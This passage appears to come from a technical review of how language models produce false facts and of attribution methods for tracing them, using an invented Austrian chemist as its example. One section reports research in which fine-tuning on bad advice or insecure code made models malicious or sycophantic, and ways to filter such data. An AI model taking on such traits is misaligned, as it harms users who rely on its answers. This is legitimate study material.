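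These experiments are strong evidence that true text can produce false answers. The effect of model size is less certain. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models on Wikipedia and found that those with about 400 million parameters recalled rare facts better than those with about 200 million. Their training text was more realistic than Zhang and colleagues' text, but Zhang and colleagues tested a much wider range of sizes, up to 13 billion parameters.

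Overshadowing needs a different diagnosis from a missing fact, because the model may have learned the right answer. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's predictions for a full prompt with its predictions for the same prompt with some words masked, then amplified the difference. This produced gains of 13% to 28% on three sets of questions without retraining the model.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for similar failures in recent commercial models. They described a scientist in terms that fitted two people, then added a fact that ruled one out. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. In many cases the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant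 facts separately, so it had learned them but failed to use them. The researchers attribute this to associations that are frequent in pre-training, but their evidence comes from the models' answers and doesn't identify the text that created those associations.

### Associations between words

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, trace false answers to combinations of words in the prompt, which need not be next to each other. They define the strength of an association as

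Ψ = ln [P(answer contains "Vienna" | prompt contains the words) / P(answer contains "Vienna")].

If "Vienna" appears in 1% of all answers but in 30% of answers to prompts that contain "Austrian" and "chemist", Ψ is ln 30, or about 3.4. The model gives a false answer when that answer's associations with the prompt are stronger than those of the right answer.

For example, OLMo-7B named singers born elsewhere when the researchers prompted it about a successful singer born in New York. When they added that the singer never watched *The Lion King*, the model became more likely to name Elton John despite the word "never", apparently because he composed songs for the film.

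Sun and colleagues look for the words that cause a false answer by generating many new prompts that contain random parts of the original and recording which parts bring the false answer back. This is more informative than removing one word from one prompt, because it tests whether the same combination of words causes the error in different contexts. They report that this method identified more of the causal combinations than standard methods of scoring the words in a prompt.

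They also found that the combinations it identified were associated with the same answers in OLMo's training data. We would expect this agreement if the model learned the associations there, but a correlation doesn't show that it did. Thousands of documents may also contribute to a single pattern, such as "Austrian" with "chemist".

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to measure causal effects of training data, not just correlations, without retraining the model. They considered three shortcuts a model might take when asked where someone was born. It could repeat an exact sentence it had read, name the place that most often follows a phrase such as "was born in", or name the place that most often appears with the person. The third shortcut would give the wrong answer for Barack Obama, who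 was born in Honolulu, because Chicago appears with him more often than any other place in the data they describe.

A simple comparison would be misleading, because common facts differ from rare ones in many ways. Elazar and colleagues therefore drew a diagram of what they assumed causes what and used it to decide which other factors to hold fixed. They compared predictions among cases where those factors were the same and averaged the results:

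P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z).

*X* is the statistic under study, *Y* is whether the model gives the answer that the shortcut predicts, and *Z* stands for the other factors. The notation do(X) means setting *X* by intervention instead of observing it. The estimated effects were significant for all three shortcuts across 32 models. These estimates are better evidence than raw counts, but they depend on the diagram. They could be wrong if the diagram omits a factor that affects both the text and the predictions.

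Shortcuts are sometimes justified. Elazar and colleagues note that if a model has no information about Enrico Fermi's birthplace, Rome is a reasonable guess from his Italian name. For the Austrian chemists, the shortcut based on "was born in" would give much the same result as the base rate.

Christoph and colleagues estimated how often such guesses succeed. They counted how many Wikipedia sentences mentioned both halves of each fact in a multiple-choice test, then fitted a curve for the probability of a correct answer after *x* such sentences:

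F(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α.

The value of α depends on the model. For the paper's best model it was 0.12, which gives 19% after one sentence and 49% after 100. With no sentences, the curve gives 12% for every model. The paper suggests that the models made educated guesses or learned the answer from related facts, or that the simple word matching missed some sentences.

The test made the models choose an answer, so by the same curve 88% of their answers to such questions were wrong. A benchmark that counts only correct answers treats the lucky guesses as factual knowledge. The wrong guesses probably come from the same associations as the lucky ones, so an investigator would not find a separate cause for each wrong answer.

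### Fine-tuning on facts the model has not learned

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to answer questions it has no information about. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the correct birthplaces of 1,000 obscure people who don't appear in the pre-training data. The model can fit these examples by memorising each birthplace, or partly by learning to confidently name a city in response to any birthplace question. If it learns to do this, its answer about Halden will depend on true examples about other people.

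In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues studied fine-tuning on new information. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, hallucination rates fell at first and rose later in training, so the harm depended on how long training continued as well as on whether the facts were new.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses invented biographies in which a model can predict certain words only if it has learned about that person, which separates factual knowledge from general skill with language. Miao and Kearns found in fine-tuning experiments that models made fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once in the data. The models also spent less time on plateaus, where training continues without much improvement.

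Guo and Li argue that extra fine-tuning on arbitrary facts should help, because it leads a model to devote more memory to them. This may not contradict the 2024 result, since training a model to memorise one set of facts could improve its answers about those facts while making it more likely to guess about others. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to test the model on facts about people that appear in neither stage of training, such as Halden's birthplace in this example.

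### One text that leaks into other answers

The causes so far have been spread over many examples, but a single text can also cause errors on subjects it never mentions. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) calls this priming. The researchers assembled 1,320 varied texts, many of them strange, and trained language models on them through either continued pre-training or fine-tuning. They compared each model's responses to unrelated prompts before and after training. After learning a new text, a model sometimes used words from it where they did not belong.

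Similarly, suppose the last training text a developer adds is a story about a goatherd who becomes mayor of Vienna. If the model then starts to answer "Vienna" when asked where Halden and other people were born, the story caused the errors, even though it doesn't say where anyone was born.

The probability that the model gave to a text's key words before learning it predicted the amount of priming. Two remedies reduced priming by 50% to 95% while the model still learned the text. One adds intermediate steps towards the new information to the text, and the other discards part of the change to the model's parameters.

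Attribution to one document could succeed here, because the developer has copies of the model from before and after training on the story and can measure its effect directly. An influence estimate might also rank the story highly, because training on it changes the probability of "Vienna" in general. A search for text about Austrian chemists would miss it. But the experiment measures effects soon after a model learns a text, and the effect of a story from early in pre-training could fade long before a user asks about Halden.

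### What a correct diagnosis would contain

For the base-rate example, a correct diagnosis consists of three facts about the data and the training. The data identified Halden as an Austrian chemist but gave no birthplace. Of the Austrian chemists whose birthplaces the data did give, 60% were born in Vienna. Fine-tuning rewarded the model for naming a city when it had little evidence.

Each part answers a different contrastive question. The distribution of birthplaces explains why the model chose Vienna over Linz. The gap in the data explains why it didn't answer Graz, provided there was reason to expect a page about her birthplace. The training incentive explains why it named a city instead of declining to answer, regardless of which internal circuits make a model decline.

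An investigator can check the first part of this diagnosis without retraining by asking the model about people who don't exist. If the model also gives Vienna a probability of about 0.60 as the birthplace of several invented Austrian chemists, it probably isn't using anything specific to Halden. If the probability is 0.20 for them and 0.60 for her, something in the data ties her to Vienna, and searching for particular documents makes sense again. The invented names should sound like hers, because a name can suggest a region or a social class.

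This kind of explanation would disappoint someone who wants to know whom to blame, because the biographers did nothing wrong. The developer's choice of incentives is the most likely target for a complaint, but it affects every question the model might guess at.

### Attribution to groups

A defender of attribution could reply that this rules out only single-document explanations. The 240 biographies have a group effect of 0.60, which a developer could confirm by retraining. Dai and colleagues measured such effects for grammar by removing 60,000 sentences at once. Influence scores can also be informative on average even when the top-ranked results are poor. Sindlinger and colleagues found that sentences containing a grammatical phenomenon had a larger average influence than other sentences for most combinations of phenomenon, method and amount of training data. This held even for some phenomena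 that appeared in only about half of the top ten results.

The reply is correct but incomplete. If an influence method gave all 240 biographies slightly positive scores and the other 160 slightly negative ones, an investigator could discover the pattern without suspecting it in advance. That would be more than a search for similar text could achieve.

Attributing the answer to a group of documents would still require accurate scores for hundreds of tiny effects, and the effects of the 240 biographies sum to only 0.24. The investigator would also have to decide which documents belong in the group. Biographies of Austrian physicists and concert programmes that make "Vienna" a common word may contribute too. The fine-tuning examples that reward guessing belong to a separate group.

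A group of documents large enough to account for the answer is too long to read through, and it contains too much valuable training data to delete. The useful finding is that most of the chemists in these documents were born in Vienna. A developer who already suspected this could confirm it by counting birthplaces, without using an attribution method.

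## Concept attribution: which internal concepts produced the answer

Counting birthplaces can confirm a suspicion about the data, but it doesn't show what happened inside the model when it answered "Vienna". An investigator can ask which internal state led to "Vienna", and separately which data led to that state.

Identifying the internal concepts that produced an answer doesn't identify the training data the model learned them from. Suppose a strong internal link between Austria and Vienna produced the error. The model could have learned that link from hundreds of biographies, from concert programmes or from three pages about Halden.

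### Steerling-8B's exact sum

Guide Labs built Steerling-8B so that every output score passes through a layer of concepts. Just before the model scores the possible tokens, it has condensed the text so far into a vector *h* of 4,096 numbers. The concept layer splits this vector into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

*k* is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 named concepts, and *u* is a weighted sum of vectors for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model formed during training. The residual ε is whatever remains. Guide Labs produced the named concepts by having a language model tag about 44 million passages and grouping the tags into concepts, then trained a classifier to label the training text with them.

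A token's score is the product of *h* with that token's own vector *W*, so it splits in the same way:

score = k·W + u·W + ε·W.

Each concept's contribution is its activation, a number between 0 and 1, multiplied by how well the concept's vector matches the token's vector. The final version of the model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token.

Suppose that, for the Halden question, "Austrian cities" has an activation of 0.7 and "chemists" has 0.3. Both concepts match "Vienna" with a strength of 3.0 and "Graz" with a strength of 2.0.

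| Source of the score | Vienna | Graz | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Austrian cities" | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| "Chemists" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Residual | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

A difference of 1.0 makes Vienna *e* times as probable as Graz, or about 2.7 times.

The numbers in the Vienna column add up exactly, but we can't tell from them that the answer is wrong. If a user asks about Anna Leitner, an Austrian chemist who really was born in Vienna, the model could produce the same activations and the same total of 4.0, so the column doesn't explain why the false answer is false.

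The last column is more useful because it suggests that general associations with Austria and chemistry favoured Vienna, and that nothing else distinguished the two cities. If the model had learned something specific about Halden, that knowledge would probably appear in the residual or in an unnamed concept, because a library of topics is unlikely to include the birthplace of one obscure chemist.

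Guide Labs' own example has the same limitation. For the question about putting all one's savings into one stock, the highest-ranked concepts include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". These concepts describe the subject and style of the reply, and would fit bad advice as well as good advice.

The exactness of the sum is weak evidence that the concepts mean anything. Guide Labs defines the residual as *h* − *k* − *u*, so the three parts would add up to *h* even if *k* and *u* were built from random vectors with random names.

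### What faithfulness requires

Guide Labs calls an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the scores predict, within a set tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model. Validity means that the interventions produce states like those the model encountered in training, since its response to a completely unfamiliar state would be weak evidence of how it normally works.

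In the example, setting "Austrian cities" to zero lowers Vienna's score by exactly 2.1, to 1.9, provided the residual is held at its old value. Recalculating the residual would add the 2.1 back. Graz's score falls by 1.4, to 1.6. The attribution is perfectly faithful, but switching off Vienna's largest contributor does not correct the error, because Vienna still scores higher than Graz.

The exact prediction also covers only edits to the concept layer. 32 earlier layers have already processed the question, and the sum doesn't show how they produced the concept activations. Guide Labs acknowledges this limit and does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

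To steer the model towards a concept, Guide Labs also adds the concept's vector at earlier layers, where the effect is no longer a simple sum. At the end of pre-training, about a third of the less frequent concepts did not activate at any steering strength. Guide Labs attributed this to a failure of validity, because training had never included such injections, and added four short training phases that included them.

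In a test with 72 concepts, a language model rated steered text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the target concept and how well it read. After a round of further training that also changed much else, the concept rating rose from 1.07 to 1.25 and the readability rating from 0.97 to 1.06. Both gains are modest. The test measures whether a text takes up a topic, so it provides no evidence that steering can replace a false birthplace with the true one.

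### Leakage and coverage

Besides faithfulness in this causal sense, Guide Labs requires each concept's name to describe it accurately. This requirement fails when a concept carries information that its name doesn't mention, which is called concept leakage. In Guide Labs' example, a concept called "sports" also encodes gender. The concept's numerical contribution is still correct, but a reader who sees only the name will misunderstand what contributed.

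Leakage would be easy to miss in the Halden case. Suppose the "chemists" concept is slightly more active for people whom the training data connect with Viennese laboratories. The table would show 0.9 from "chemists", and an investigator would conclude that her profession mattered, when it was the information about Vienna hidden in that concept's activation that produced the answer.

Training can cause leakage because it favors encoding useful information in any channel that affects the model's predictions. To counter this, Guide Labs sometimes replaced the model's concept activations with the correct labels during pre-training. It phased this out during the later round of training because correct labels are not available when the model answers users.

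Guide Labs also had a language model rate how well each concept's name matched the words the concept promotes most. The average rating was 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5. This is fairly good evidence that the names suit the concepts' vectors, but the ratings can't rule out leakage, because hidden information about Vienna could affect when "chemists" is active without changing which words it promotes.

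Coverage is the share of a prediction that comes from concepts and not from the residual. Guide Labs measures it as

coverage = (|k·W| + |u·W|) / (|k·W| + |u·W| + |ε·W|).

For "Vienna" in the example, coverage is 3.0 / 4.0, or 75%. Steerling-8B averages 87.6%, but this includes the 101,196 concepts without names, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction people can read. If the 2.1 came from an unnamed concept instead of "Austrian cities", coverage would still be 75%.

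The absolute values can also mislead. Suppose named concepts contribute +3.0 to a score, unnamed concepts −3.0 and the residual +4.0. The two groups of concepts cancel, so the residual supplies the entire net score of 4.0, yet the formula gives a coverage of 60%.

A developer could reach 100% coverage by removing the residual. When Guide Labs tried this on a smaller model, accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the model that kept it. Guide Labs points out that removing the residual guarantees perfect coverage by construction, so the figure is not a sign of a better decomposition. It kept the residual, which was the right choice for capability, but the residual is also one of the most likely places for information about a rare fact to end up.

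### Why the model gave an answer at all

A list of concepts that favour Vienna doesn't explain why the model named a city instead of admitting ignorance. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied this question in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the model that represents internal activity as features, patterns that often correspond to something a person can name. They then graphed how features affect one another and the output.

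When a user asks a question, "can't answer" features are active by default. If the question is about a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names and answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers. For Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, they aren't suppressed, and the model says it can't find such a person.

The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model said fairly consistently that he plays chess. Turning down the "unknown name" or "can't answer" features had the same effect. Because these interventions changed the behaviour as predicted, they are strong evidence that the features help determine whether this model answers.

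They suggest that some confabulations occur when the known-name features activate for a name the model recognizes, even though it can't recall the fact requested. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, but the model couldn't recall a correct title.

Halden's case could be similar. A single accurate page describing her as an Austrian chemist may have made her name familiar to the model without supplying a birthplace. An investigator with access to the model could check whether the known-name features are more active for her than for invented Austrian chemists, and whether turning them down makes the model decline to answer. If both are true, the page may have contributed to the error.

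This mechanism explains why the model answered at all, but not why it said chess rather than tennis for Batkin, or Vienna rather than Linz for Halden. It also doesn't identify which training examples created the default refusal or which taught the model when to override it.

The method often fails to produce an explanation. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms. An investigator who starts with a particular confabulation can't choose an easier prompt, so the chance of a clear result may well be lower than the published examples suggest.

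### Following an error through the layers

In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) look for where a model turns towards a wrong answer. At each layer, they take the model's internal values at the position where the answer will appear and use them to score every word in the vocabulary, as if that layer were the last. They use the highest-scoring words as the points of a map.

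They connect the words by changing the prompt. For each word *v* on the map, they find the prompt token that supports it most, replace that token with an unrelated one, and run the model again. The strength of the link from *v* to another word *w* is

P(w | original prompt) − P(w | changed prompt).

In one example, the prompt mentions a river and a bank, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters treats the bank as a financial institution. The map at layer 15 contains words such as "river" and "water". By layers 23 and 27, "money" and "finance" dominate. For Halden, the maps might show several Austrian cities in the middle layers and mostly Vienna in the later ones.

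The links are weaker evidence than their name, "causal tracing", suggests. Suppose replacing "Austrian" in the Halden question makes both "Alps" and "Vienna" less likely. This shows that both depend on "Austrian", but not that the model reached "Vienna" by way of "Alps". To test that, a researcher would have to change the internal representation of "Alps" without changing the prompt.

Bhatia and colleagues compared their method with ten others on prompts in which a small cue settles an ambiguity, using four models with up to about 1 billion parameters. They turned each method's output into a short explanation, and a language model scored how faithful it was. Their method averaged 0.71 out of 1, compared with 0.59 for the best alternative. But the judge was given only the prompt, the model's answer, the correct answer and the explanation, so it could reward an explanation that sounded right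 but could not check it against what happened inside the model. A small, informal comparison with human ratings has the same weakness.

They also calculated what share of the words' alignment with the internal state belonged to the interpretation that the context supports. At the final layer, this share correlated with the error rate at −0.86. Such a strong correlation is unsurprising, since the final layer's values determine the answer almost directly. Calculating the share requires knowing which interpretation is right, so it is easier to use for describing a known error than for detecting a new one.

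One case from Bhatia and colleagues resembles a false birthplace. A prompt describes Elon Ganor, a technology entrepreneur and photographic artist, and the model favours the name Elon Musk. They attribute this to descriptions that appear with Musk far more often in training text. That explanation is plausible, and it resembles how frequent facts overshadow rare ones in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. However, Bhatia and colleagues inferred this cause from the model's internal state and didn't examine any training data.

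### Concepts found after training

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B to have concepts. To find concepts in other models, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal values as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Someone then names each feature by looking at the text that activates it. If the dictionary contained a feature for Vienna, an investigator could check whether it was active when the model answered the Halden question.

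The features may depend more on the procedure used to find them than on the model. Guide Labs cites findings by Korznikov and colleagues from 2026 that autoencoders with different random seeds produce different sets of features. Random baselines also matched fully trained autoencoders on two common tests, which measure whether a few features are enough to detect a property of the text and whether editing features changes the model's output as intended. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the weaknesses of competing methods, but it is fair to expect any method to be compared with random baselines.

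Such a result is possible because a large dictionary contains so many directions that a few are likely to match almost any label. Finding a feature that is active for "Vienna" after searching tens of thousands is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it to represent the city. Even if editing the feature changes the answer, the investigator should, as a control, search a random dictionary just as thoroughly and check whether the best feature there changes the answer equally well.

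The findings don't refute Anthropic's account of familiar names, which used a different kind of stand-in and made specific predictions about each intervention's effect.

Patchscopes, one of the ten methods that Bhatia and colleagues compared with theirs, can describe internal activity in ordinary language. In the Halden case, a description such as "unsure, probably Vienna" would give the investigator reason to suspect a guess. The investigator would still need to test the description by intervention, as with any account of an internal state, and it would not identify a training document.

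### From a concept to the training data

*Concept Influence* (Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tries to connect the two questions. In place of the loss on one output, its influence function uses activity along a direction *v* in the model's internal values, for instance one that separates malicious replies from ordinary ones:

score(z) = ∇(v·a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here a(x) is the model's internal values at one layer when it processes text *x*, so v·a(x) measures how active the concept is. The rest is the usual formula, apart from a sign that depends on the convention. The aim is to find examples that matter for a general behaviour rather than ones that only share words with a single reply.

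The researchers fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or faulty arithmetic. Training on such examples can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects. The researchers ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" or a "sycophancy" direction and removed those at the top or bottom of the ranking. They then fine-tuned again and had a language model rate the replies.

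Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait, and training only on the top 10% to 20% could produce a more malicious model than training on the full dataset. *Concept Influence* generally did better than ordinary influence functions. These results come from retrained models, so they are good evidence that the method finds groups of examples that cause a broad trait.

It takes as long as an ordinary influence function, about 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, not counting the preparation of the Hessian. A simplified version, Vector Filter, takes 57 seconds. It scores each example by v·a(z), which is how active the concept is when the model processes that example. On a real collection of conversations, fine-tuning on the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score as fine-tuning on all of them, and lowered the "evil" score from about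 2.3 to 0.8 out of 100. But Vector Filter sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples were unlike the test questions, as with the faulty arithmetic.

Vector Filter has a more basic problem in explaining a single false birthplace, because its formula doesn't include the user's question. Given a direction for "Vienna", it would rank pages the same way for Mira Halden as for Anna Leitner, putting those where Vienna is most prominent at the top. The full method does use the question, but it still looks for what made the concept active, and the concept would also have to be active if "Vienna" were the correct answer.

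The results of *Concept Influence* also depend on which direction the investigator chooses. When the researchers grouped examples by sparse-autoencoder features, the method was more informative than ordinary influence. For a violent reply about revenge, it gave high ranks to features for conspiracy theories and criminality, while ordinary influence favored features for legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Someone investigating malice knows in advance which concept to choose, but someone investigating "Vienna" would have to choose between the city, Austrian chemists and the sense that a name is familiar. Each choice could lead to different documents.

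None of these experiments traced a specific factual error. The medical and arithmetic datasets contain many false statements, but the researchers measured whether training on them made the model malicious or sycophantic, not whether it repeated a particular falsehood.

### From an attention head to the training data

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traces parts of the model instead of concepts. Its main target is the induction head, a component that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Mira Halden" and later "Mira" again, an induction head helps the model predict "Halden". The paper also studies heads that attend to the previous token.

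Their score is an influence function restricted to the parameters of the head being studied, with the loss on an answer replaced by a test of the head's function. For an induction head, the test measures how well the model completes repeated patterns in sequences of random tokens, so the result doesn't depend on what any text is about.

They worked with four Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters, whose training data and order are public. They repeated the original training over the period when the heads normally form, but blocked updates from the highest-scoring examples, up to 10% of the total. The heads formed later or more weakly. Duplicating high-scoring examples made the heads form sooner. Blocking or duplicating random examples had little effect. The highest-ranked texts were often repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML and strings of meaningless characters.

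This is a stronger test than finding that the top examples look relevant, because few people would have guessed that meaningless strings matter. Chen and colleagues also wrote programs to generate similar repetitive text. Adding this text to the training data raised the heads' scores by about 10% to 16% in all four models.

The same experiments show why a head can rarely be attributed to a few documents. Most of the altered models eventually reached scores similar to the originals. Induction heads continued to develop even when the researchers randomly blocked 95% of the examples in part of the training run. High-scoring texts affected how quickly the heads formed, but the models could learn the same mechanism from almost any large sample of the data.

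Suppose an investigator found that an attention head carried "Austrian" from the question to the point where the model chose "Vienna". Tracing that head back to the training data might lead to XML files and tables, and retraining might confirm that they helped to form it. Those documents would be a cause of the false answer, but also of many true answers that use the same head, so deleting them would be a poor way to correct one chemist's birthplace.

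Chen and colleagues didn't test a factual error either. They suggest that their method could also work on single neurons and sparse-autoencoder features, which would allow a more relevant target. An investigator could, for example, look for the training examples that taught a model to treat a name as familiar, and check whether removing them made it decline to answer about Halden. To explain why the model chose Vienna over Graz, the investigator would have to target an internal state that differs between Halden and other Austrian chemists. If the model was only guessing from the base rate, there may be no such state.

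## Testing a diagnosis by changing the data and retraining

An influence score or a list of active concepts suggests that the model would have answered differently without certain text. The most direct test is to change that text, retrain the model with everything else the same, and repeat the question. Any difference between the models beyond the usual noise of training then comes from the change. Counts and correlations are weaker evidence because the text that goes with an answer differs from other text in many ways.

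### Four ways to change the data

Removing pages and retraining shows whether the confabulation depended on them, given the rest of the training data. Removal also shortens the training data, which can itself affect the model. Replacing the pages with unrelated text of the same length avoids this, but the result then depends partly on the replacement text.

A developer could make a much narrower edit by changing only the word "Vienna" to "Graz" on three pages. This removes support for the false answer and adds support for the true one, while deleting only the sentence about the birthplace would just remove support for the false answer. If the edit corrects the model's answer and the deletion doesn't, the correction depended on the added support for Graz.

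Adding text to the training data shows whether that text is enough to produce an answer. In one test from *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), researchers removed the true versions of some facts and added 800 false examples for each. Two small models then gave the false answer to all 55 test prompts, including 11 that supplied the truth. But the larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still gave the true answer to 10 of 11 questions that asked for the fact in reverse and to 9 of 11 multiple-choice questions. The false examples were enough to change one kind of answer, but they didn't displace the fact everywhere. An investigator should therefore ask about Halden's birthplace in more than one form.

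### Removing the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) ran an early large-scale test of this kind in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They had already found that models answered trivia questions more accurately when more training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to over 55% on questions with about 10,000.

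To find out whether the documents were responsible, they trained one model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4 and another on C4 without the documents relevant to several hundred questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on questions that had few, because both models answered those poorly. The question about Halden's birthplace would be in the second group.

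Removing the documents cut C4 by about 30%, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had removed, but shorter training could have lowered accuracy on those questions too. Comparing them with questions whose documents were still in the data would have been more informative. The removal was also imprecise. When the researchers read a sample of 300 matching documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question.

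### Repeating a short stretch of training

Nadkarni and colleagues avoided the difference in training length by replacing documents instead of deleting them. They also needed far less computation by repeating only a short stretch of training. They used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, whose training data and its order are public.

Their method has three stages. First, they choose a checkpoint and pick facts that the model has just learned, meaning it got them wrong at every earlier checkpoint but right at this one and for some time afterwards. Second, they search the text between the previous checkpoint and this one for documents related to those facts. Third, they replace those documents with unrelated ones and retrain from the previous checkpoint. They repeated 500 steps of training for the smaller model and 150 for the larger. Over 96% of the replacement documents had exactly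 as many tokens as the originals.

The first experiment asked the model to choose among candidate answers to questions about simple facts, such as the capital of France. Replacing every document that mentioned both entities in a fact, such as Paris and France, changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents and lowered accuracy. But accuracy was still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that type of fact. The model may have learned part of the fact from earlier text, or put it together from several documents.

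Replacing every document that mentioned either entity stopped the learning completely, but it changed between 17.3% and 43.7% of the documents. This places the cause somewhere in all the text about, for example, Paris or France, which is too broad to be a useful diagnosis. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in these experiments, so general damage to the model does not explain the result.

The researchers also took documents that mentioned both entities from the next stretch of training and trained the model on them earlier. The model learned more of the facts early, but not all of them, whereas the original model had learned them all by the end of that next stretch. To test editing, the researchers swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. This changed less than 1% of the text but reduced the models' tendency to do better on sentences that fitted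 the stereotype.

For exam-style questions, whose answers are often not names, they replaced the 1,000 documents that a search ranked highest for each question. They tried this with BM25 and with DPR, which compares vectors. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Questions and model | Original data | BM25 results replaced | DPR results replaced | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, 1B | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 25.0 |
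| SciQ, 7B | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 | 25.0 |
| MMLU, 1B | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.9 |
| MMLU, 7B | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 | 26.9 |
| OpenBookQA, 1B | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 27.6 |
| OpenBookQA, 7B | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 27.6 |

On SciQ, a set of science questions, replacing the BM25 results removed nearly two thirds of the smaller model's advantage over the baseline. So texts that merely share words with a question can together have a large effect on performance. BM25 had a larger effect than DPR throughout, but it also replaced 1.6 to 1.8 times as much text, which could explain some of the difference.

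The column for the original data also shows how noisy retraining is. The researchers had chosen questions that the model answered correctly at that checkpoint. When they repeated that stretch of training from the same starting point, with the same data in the same order, accuracy on those questions was only 78% to 90%. They attribute the variation to spreading training across many processors. A single run in which the model's answer for Halden's birthplace changed from Vienna to Graz would therefore be weak evidence that the data change was responsible, even with a fixed seed.

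All the factual tests concern correct answers. Nadkarni and colleagues stopped models from learning truths and helped them learn truths sooner, but they did not look for the text behind a false answer. Their experiments also cover only early pre-training. They show that the method can detect the effect of a group of documents. A falsehood that a model learned from text should respond similarly to changes in the training data, but a guess from general patterns may not.

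### Removing random text as a control

When accuracy falls after a large amount of training data is removed, the missing facts may be responsible, or the model may have had too little text to learn from. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these explanations. The researchers took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued training it on several versions of a Persian text collection. They then tested it in Persian on 500 facts, each with four plausible wrong answers.

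| Change to the Persian text | Share of text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.6% |
| Sentences with both subject and answer removed | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| All sentences with the subject removed | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Sentences with the subject replaced by neutral ones | 8.1% | 28.0% |
| Random sentences removed | 7.8% | 47.2% |

The random removal left every sentence about the tested subjects and answers in place, and accuracy did not fall. This is strong evidence that the drop from 46.6% to 32.4% came from losing text about the subjects rather than text in general. The English model scored 26.0% before training on any Persian, so 32.4% is not far above what a model can get without the facts.

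The neutral sentences, which mentioned the subject without giving the facts, lowered accuracy more than removal did. Oji and colleagues suggest that these sentences may have weakened what the model had learned about the subject in English, or that the repetitive text did harm. Either way, replacement text can have effects of its own, so an investigator who replaces pages should try more than one kind of replacement.

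Removing sentences that contain both the subject and the answer was also not enough. A page can name Halden in one sentence and mention "her native Vienna" in the next, and a sentence-by-sentence filter would keep both. Some information also transferred from English to Persian. Even after the full removal, the model correctly answered in Persian 39.9% of the facts it got right in English, compared with 24.4% of those it got wrong. In the Halden case, the investigator should therefore look for German pages as well as English ones.

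### Influential examples and what they can teach

If an attribution method has found the right examples, removing them should change the model more than removing random ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They studied abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention, took 1,600 from each end of the ranking, and retrained with the data in a fixed order.

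Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Neither reliably did better than the same change to random examples, and abstention sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Changing more examples did not help. The researchers then kept the questions but rewrote the responses as refusals to answer. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which two of the models abstained.

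| Examples with rewritten responses | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 46.9% |
| Random | 38.5% | 50.2% |
| Predicted to encourage abstention | 43.0% | 59.7% |
| Predicted to discourage abstention | 49.0% | 63.3% |

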